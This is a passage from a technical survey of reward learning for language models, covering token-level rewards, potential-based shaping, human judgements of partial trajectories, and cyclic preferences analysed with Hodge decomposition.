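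The split is also useful for search, because searching for the continuation with the highest reward plus future value is the same as searching for the most probable one under the trained policy. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries during generation improved the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

The level of these rewards can mislead a developer who monitors training. Averaged over the reference policy's choices, the log-ratio reward equals −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start of training and negative later. In the example, the first token's reward averages (0.57 − 1.43)/2 = −0.43. If the reference policy was trained on the preferred responses, as is common, the average reward of those responses should fall even when training goes well. Only the gap between preferred and rejected responses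 reflects preferences.

### Assuming a preference at every position

In *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026) obtain token rewards by making a stronger assumption about people's preferences. They apply the Bradley–Terry model to each pair of prefixes of the same length and multiply the probabilities. This moves the sum over tokens in the training objective outside the logarithm of the logistic function.

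With this change, the loss depends on how the total log-ratio difference is split across tokens. Suppose two tokens contribute differences of 2 and 0 in favour of the preferred response, or 1 and 1. DPO's loss is 0.13 in both cases because it depends only on the total. The new loss is 0.82 in the first case and 0.63 in the second, so training favours an even spread, although comparisons of whole responses don't support that choice. Developers can also apply the assumption to longer chunks. If the whole response is one chunk, the method is ordinary DPO.

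The tea example shows a weakness in the theory of Oi and colleagues. They treat two token rewards as equivalent if they differ by any function of the earlier tokens, and prove that each class contains exactly one log-ratio reward. Such a shift can change a response's total, because it subtracts a baseline at each prefix without adding the matching term to the previous token. For the token rewards in the first column of the table, the equivalent log-ratio reward gives "yes" and "no" 0 and has the same last four numbers as the DPO column. "Yes please" and "no thanks" then tie at 0.38, although their scores were 3 and 1. The totals are preserved only if the initial split already credits each token with the value of what can follow.

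### Token rewards from demonstrations

Rewards for single tokens can come from example responses as well as from comparisons. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning on example responses is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. As in the economists' choice models, the log-probabilities are a shaped version of the reward, so there is no need to estimate the value of a prefix.

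Log-probabilities are never positive, so maximising their sum favours short responses. The researchers therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. This removes much of the length bias, but the new reward is not equivalent to the original. The checkpoint's log-probabilities are themselves a shaped reward, so the difference rewards what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning. The paper therefore proves only that an improvement under the new reward carries over to the true one, less 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the length of the response. For a response of 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the deduction is 10.

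Training on these rewards nevertheless gave better results than plain fine-tuning for four pretrained models and four sets of test prompts. When the researchers changed a pay multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in an arithmetic problem, the wrong digit received a low reward.

### Spreading an outcome reward over steps

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, such as 1 for a correct answer. Several methods from 2026 use a potential to move part of this reward to earlier steps.

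*HarnessMDP* (2026) studies software that steers a fixed language model, for example by telling it to check or revise its work. The paper restates the shaping guarantee for this setting and warns that rewarding each check or revision directly may encourage needless ones. Its experiments all use a potential of zero, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a method. In its scenarios, two agents with private information have to agree on a plan. For instance, whether Leo should review Maya's slides or give her presentation depends on whether she can attend. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact and have no correct plan in common. After every turn, the program asks the agent for a tentative plan. The potential is 0.25 if the plan fits the version the agent is in. Once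 the fact is known, the potential rises by 0.10 if the plan from the other version would fail in this one.

Suppose the potential rises from 0 to 0.35 when Maya says she can attend, and the conversation ends with a reward of 1. The turn that prompted her answer earns 0.35 and the last turn earns 0.65. Because the potential is zero at the start and end of every conversation, shaping doesn't change any conversation's total reward or the ranking of policies.

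The trained agent succeeded in 28.3% of the 240 test tasks, up from 20.4% before training. PPO with the same reward at the end succeeded in 25.0%, and GRPO in 26.3%. These are 68, 60 and 63 successes, so the trained agent's advantage over either could be due to chance.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) divides the outcome reward among segments of a model's reasoning. Each segment's weight depends on how much it raises the probability that the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution, which can be computed without generating extra text. If the weights add up to one, the total reward is unchanged, so poor estimates can give credit to the wrong segments but cannot change the optimal policy. Credit can be misplaced when a problem has several quite different solutions, because the method underestimates the value of reasoning that leads to a solution not among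 its references.

Other papers cite the shaping theorem under conditions that weaken its guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model's tool use by the change in a trial answer's correctness. It calls the theorem a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee, because GRPO then normalises the rewards within each group. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on predicted length and recommends keeping it fixed while the policy trains. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its shaping preserves the optimal policy, but its shaping rewards add up to a bonus for the quality of the final response. A bonus that differs between responses can change which one is best. The sum would have been zero if the final potential had been zero.

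### Changing the optimum to save tokens

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, depart from the theorem on purpose. Their potential is the share of short trial answers that are correct when the model has to stop reasoning at that point. A segment of reasoning receives the outcome reward plus a multiple of

γₖΦ(next) − Φ(current),

where γₖ falls from 1 to 0.9 as the segment gets longer. This is the discount error described earlier, used as a penalty for length. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 costs 0.08 before scaling, while one that leaves it at 0 costs nothing. The researchers prove that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones, so the change affects mainly the choice among correct solutions. Each segment also gets credit only for its own change in potential, not for later changes, so the telescoping argument would not apply even with γₖ = 1.

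On five mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 2.6, 3.8 and 3.1 percentage points higher than with GRPO for three models, which used 23–32% fewer tokens. Much of the saving may not come from the length penalty, because an earlier method without one, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), used 14–24% fewer tokens than GRPO, though its accuracy was about the same for two of the three models.

Ai and colleagues criticise MRT for encouraging a model to get into difficulty to earn a bonus for recovering. This is doubtful because, by their own formula, MRT's advantage equals (1 + α) times the outcome minus α times the potential before the segment, where α is a positive constant. The subtracted term is a baseline, so it does not change the direction of the average update. Any such tendency would have to come from noise, clipping or other departures from the exact update.

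### Judging a segment that is not finished

Instead of inferring step rewards from outcomes, researchers can show people short segments of behaviour and ask which is better. The answer now depends on what people count. They may add up the reward within the segment, or they may look at where it leads. Three models describe the options. Each puts a score into the logistic function:

- **Partial return** is the discounted reward within the segment.
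- **Regret** is how far the decisions in the segment fall short of optimal ones. The score is minus the regret, which is the sum of the optimal advantages.
- **Bootstrapped return** is the partial return plus the discounted value that the person expects from the last state onward.

The two-state world, with its discount of 1/2, shows how they differ. The person knows that the best returns are 4/3 from A and 2/3 from B.

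| One-step segment | Partial return | Minus regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| AB | 1 | 0 | 4/3 |
| BA | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| BB | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who judges by partial return is indifferent between BA and BB, but someone who judges by either of the other scores chooses BA 58% of the time, because it is better to be in A than in B. A learning algorithm that assumes partial return concludes from these choices that moving out of B has a reward 1/3 higher than staying. If the choices are based on regret, the algorithm learns the whole third column, and so mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward. Knox and colleagues examined this mistake in the work described earlier.

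Regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices here for segments that start in the same state. Their predictions differ when the starting states differ. For example, AA and BA have equal bootstrapped returns, but only AA contains a mistake. All three models make the same predictions when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Standard chatbot comparisons meet these conditions, so chatbot developers have not had to choose between the models.

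### Which model fits people

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed and tested the regret model. One of their examples compares a car speeding towards a wall with a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because it has not hit anything yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The researchers taught online workers the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid and asked them to compare segments. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with the regret model led to better policies.

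They also prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons reveal the optimal policies, even if people never make errors. Comparisons based on partial return can fail to do so. If all segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes none of these comparisons, although it can change the best policy in a task that ends. If each segment is one step long, the partial return also does not depend on the discount, so the data cannot reveal the discount.

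The regret model assumes that people recognise optimal decisions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often hold false beliefs about the environment. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and a person approves of it moving left because they wrongly think that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. A learner that assumes regret and knows the true layout can explain this approval only by a large reward on the left. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can attribute the approval to the value the person expects there, and learn the reward separately.

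Under their assumptions, comparisons of all partial trajectories determine a reward that ranks lotteries over endless trajectories correctly, whatever the person believes. Two simulated people shared a goal on a 5 by 5 grid, but only one thought the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both and needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster from pairs of segments that ended in the same state, because the expected value then cancels.

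The next table gives their answers to whether a learner with unlimited data is sure to find a reward that matches the person's goals.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

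The "no" at the bottom left arises because the rewards in that analysis depend only on the state and action, and because segments may start anywhere. If instead the two segments in each pair share a start and the reward may depend on the next state, a partial-return learner can fit the choices exactly with R + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value the person expects. This is potential shaping, so in an endless task with a matching discount it leaves the optimal policies unchanged, even if the person's beliefs are false. It also means that comparisons with a common start cannot fully separate the reward from V, but the remaining ambiguity is only potential shaping.

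### Influencing how people judge

If a preference model does not describe how people choose, developers can try to influence people to choose as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in grid games whose rewards they had taught to the participants. They compared how well the target model predicted the choices of the influenced participants and those of a control group.

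| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's score | 39–43 | Clear effect (p < 0.01) | Clear effect (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to compute the score | 10 | Clear effect (p < 0.01) | Clear effect (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Clear effect (p < 0.01) | No effect |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small effect (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

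The new questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In practice, developers do not have the true reward needed to calculate the displayed scores, so the other three interventions matter more. In the second game, untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted partial return. This supports the earlier finding about how people judge, and it left less room for training towards regret to have an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that computing regret tired the participants.

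A closer fit did not always produce a better reward. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what partial return can identify. In a version of the game with random outcomes, they asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them weigh both the reward so far and the prospects from the last state. The question instead moved choices significantly towards regret.

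## When human comparisons fit no reward at all

Some human choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score. If most people prefer response X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no scores can match all three majorities, because X would have to score higher than itself.

The tool for studying such cycles is the decomposition that earlier produced the divergence-free reward, but its two parts swap roles.

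### Two meanings of "divergence-free"

Human comparisons form a graph with one node for each response and an edge between any two responses that people compared. Each edge's label is the log-odds of the choice, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that people prefer the first response to the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the log-odds equal the first response's reward minus the second's. The reward is therefore a potential on the nodes, and the log-odds are its undiscounted gradient.

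| | Graph of compared responses | Decision process |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Responses | States |
| Where the reward sits | On the nodes | On the transitions |
| Gradient part | Everything a reward can express | Potential shaping, which carries no preference |
| Divergence-free part | Cycles that no reward can express | The representative, which carries all the preferences |

Suppose three states X, Y and Z form a ring. The reward is 1 for each step from X to Y, Y to Z or Z to X, and −1 for each step the other way. With equal weights, this reward is divergence-free at any discount, because the rewards leaving each state add up to zero and so do the rewards entering it. It also expresses a clear preference for going forwards. With a discount of 1/2, going round forwards for ever has a return of 2, and going backwards has a return of −2. If the same numbers are log-odds between three responses,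 no reward can express any part of them.

Apart from the discount, the mathematics is the same in both cases, and only the meaning of the numbers on the edges differs.

### Splitting the comparisons

Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye applied the decomposition to rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. Let L(i, j) be the log-odds that people prefer i to j, and w(i, j) the number of times they compared the two. The method chooses scores s that minimise

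Σ w(i, j) [L(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j))]², summed over compared pairs.

The fitted score differences are the gradient part, and the remainder is divergence-free. If people compared all pairs equally often, each response's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of responses. This generalises the Borda count, a voting rule.

Now suppose the log-odds are 1 for X over Y, for Y over Z and for Z over X, so that people choose the first of each pair about 73% of the time. Each response has log-odds of 1 against one alternative and −1 against the other, so all three scores are zero. The fitted model predicts an even split for every pair and captures none of these preferences. A chatbot trained on these scores with a KL penalty would keep its reference policy.

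Data can also contain a cyclic part when the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for X over Y, 2 for Y over Z and 1 for X over Z. The majority preferences give the order X, Y, Z, and the best-fitting scores are 1, 0 and −1. These scores imply log-odds of 1, 1 and 2, so they understate the first two preferences and overstate the third. The remainder is the same cycle as before, with 1 on each edge.

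Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If the remainder consists mostly of cycles among three items, rather than longer loops, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful but the broad order may still hold. For example, people's combined preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

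### The cycle test

Some set of scores fits the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Xing (2026) states this test for reward learning in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. The condition is necessary because score differences cancel around a cycle, by the same telescoping sum as before. To show that it is sufficient, we can give one response a score of 0 and find the others by adding log-odds along the edges. Two routes to the same response give it the same score because together they form a cycle, around which the log-odds sum to zero. In the three-response example the sum is 3, so no scores fit exactly.

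Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their statistical tests for a cyclic part have no power on a graph without cycles. This is a serious limitation for chatbot data, which often contain only one pair of responses per prompt. Each prompt then contributes a single edge, so no amount of such data can reveal a cycle.

Where cycles exist, sampling noise alone makes their sums nonzero, so a test has to check whether the remainder is larger than noise would produce. It is also important to check whether scores explain more of the data than they would if the choices were random, because least squares returns a ranking even when the choices are coin flips. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, measure the share of the data that scores explain and compare it with the share under random choices.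 In one example with sixteen comparisons of five items, scores explain 86% of the data, a share that random choices would match less than once in a thousand times. When they reverse some of the choices, the share falls to 6%, which random choices would match or exceed 90% of the time. The share is exactly zero when the data are divergence-free, as in the three-response example.

A nonzero cycle sum rules out the Bradley–Terry model, but not every model that gives each response a single score. Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and people's errors in comparing them follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. People then prefer each response to the next one down 84% of the time, and the best to the worst 98% of the time. The log-odds are about 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, so the sum around the cycle is 1.67 + 1.67 − 3.76 = −0.42, even though the judgements come from a single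 set of scores.

### Cycles from pooling

A group can produce cycles even if each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z, another as Y, Z, X, and a third as Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's paradox. The log-odds are log 2 on each edge, so the cycle sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

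Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use these probabilities as an example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They prove that any reward model has an unavoidable error that grows at least with the square of the cycle sums. They extend the result to direct preference optimisation, so leaving out the separate reward model does not avoid this error.

They also argue that cycles can harm a reward model more when it represents responses in more detail. If a model represents X and Z identically, it must give them the same score, which hides the cycle. A more detailed model can score all three responses separately, but no set of scores matches all three preferences. In experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences for jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, a more detailed model can always give the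 same scores as a coarser one, so its best possible fit cannot be worse. The rise in total error must have another cause, such as imperfect fitting.

Pooling may also explain cycles in the choices of language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes such cycles as frequent. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to compare pairs of items in four tasks. In one case, a model choosing whom a runaway car should hit chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The researchers' test, which did not assume a logistic function, rejected in nearly all cases the idea that the choices came from one ordering plus independent noise. Holding the wording and the order of presentation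 constant did not remove the cycles.

A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than a single one. The number varied by task, and Gemma 4 31B's choices required one ordering for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. The method recovered up to four orderings well in simulated data but did worse with five, so its estimate of nearly five for another model is less certain.

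### Cycles from limited attention

Even one person with a consistent reward can produce cycles, because some differences are harder to notice than others. Xing models the log-odds for a pair as

L(i, j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j) [R(i) − R(j)],

where R is the reward the person would assign after careful thought, β measures the attention the pair receives, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the response shown first. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If attention varies, the cycle sums are usually nonzero.

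In Xing's main example, the true rewards of X, Y and Z are 2, 1 and 0. People easily see that Y is better than Z and choose it 88% of the time, but the flaws that make Y and Z worse than X are subtle, so people choose X over either one only 60% of the time. The log-odds are 2, 0.4 and 0.4. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet the least-squares scores are 0.27 for X, 0.53 for Y and −0.8 for Z, which puts Y first. An exact Bradley–Terry fit gives the same wrong order.

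Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited data approaches the least-squares solution, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The learned ranking can therefore depend on how often developers ask about each pair. In this example, asking about X and Y three times as often as any other pair would put X back in first place, even with everyone's judgements unchanged.

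The information lost by fitting scores is about one eighth of the weighted squared size of the cyclic part. For the cycle with log-odds of 1 on each edge, this gives 0.125 nats per comparison, close to the exact value of 0.111.

Xing looked for cycles in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% from noise alone (p = 0.008). The cycles were detectable but very weak, since using scores lost about 0.0013 bits per comparison after correcting for noise. Xing acknowledges that the cycles do not show that limited attention is the cause, since the votes pool many people and prompts. The items compared were also whole models, so the result provides little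 evidence about cycles among responses to a single prompt.

### Adding a cyclic term

One way to keep the information that scores lose is to add a term that can represent cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does this for general comparison data. For chatbots, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, propose the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, in which the log-odds that people prefer response i to response j are

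r(i) − r(j) + v(i)ᵀ W v(j).

Here r is an ordinary reward, v(i) is a vector that the network assigns to response i, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when i and j are swapped. In two dimensions, if every v has length 1, this term is a constant times the sine of the angle between the two vectors. If three responses have equal rewards and their vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, each response is preferred to the next by the same log-odds, which forms a cycle. With a constant of about 1.15, the model reproduces the three-response example exactly.

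An earlier design, the General Preference Model, has only the cyclic term. In two dimensions it cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three members of a cycle, because a vector beats only the vectors within half a turn on one side of it. The hybrid model can represent this case by giving the fourth response a high reward.

Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where the task is mostly to pick the best of four responses. The table gives average scores, using the better of two sizes for the models with a cyclic term.

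| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Cyclic term only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The gains over Bradley–Terry are 1.7 and 0.85 points. The smaller gain is hard to interpret because removing single components from the Llama hybrids gave scores from 69.98 to 71.25. Testing whether a model picks the best response also gives little direct evidence that the new term captures real cycles.

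The term is purely cyclic only if the vectors v average to zero. In one trained model their average was (0.13, −0.51), so the term also contained some ordinary score differences. This is another gauge freedom, since moving those differences into r changes no prediction. Subtracting the average m from every vector and adding v(i)ᵀ W m to each reward would separate the score differences from the cyclic part.

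When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response to train towards. Huang and colleagues instead aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-response example, that policy picks each response a third of the time. Huang and colleagues also give the reward more weight than the cyclic term early in training. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, their chatbot had a 46.8% win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for one trained by self-play on Bradley–Terry scores. The two chatbots differed in both preference model and training schedule, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

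### Passing the test is not enough

If the cycle sums are all zero, some reward fits the choices, but it may not be the reward people would endorse after careful thought. Suppose the true rewards of X, Y and Z are again 2, 1 and 0, with equal attention to every pair, but Z has a confident tone that adds 3 to its apparent value. The log-odds are 1 for X over Y, −2 for Y over Z and 1 for Z over X, which sum to zero. The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits perfectly, with scores of 2, 1 and 3, and ranks Z first even though it is the worst response.

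Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies, because for any proposed reward, some set of default tendencies fits the data exactly. Failing the test is just as ambiguous, since the person in the attention example failed it despite having a consistent reward.

More comparisons of the same kind do not resolve this ambiguity. Even when the defaults and the level of attention are known, halving attention to a hard pair roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better. Xing therefore recommends helping people notice the differences that matter, and studying whether other measurements, such as response times, can help distinguish a small difference from one that is hard to see.
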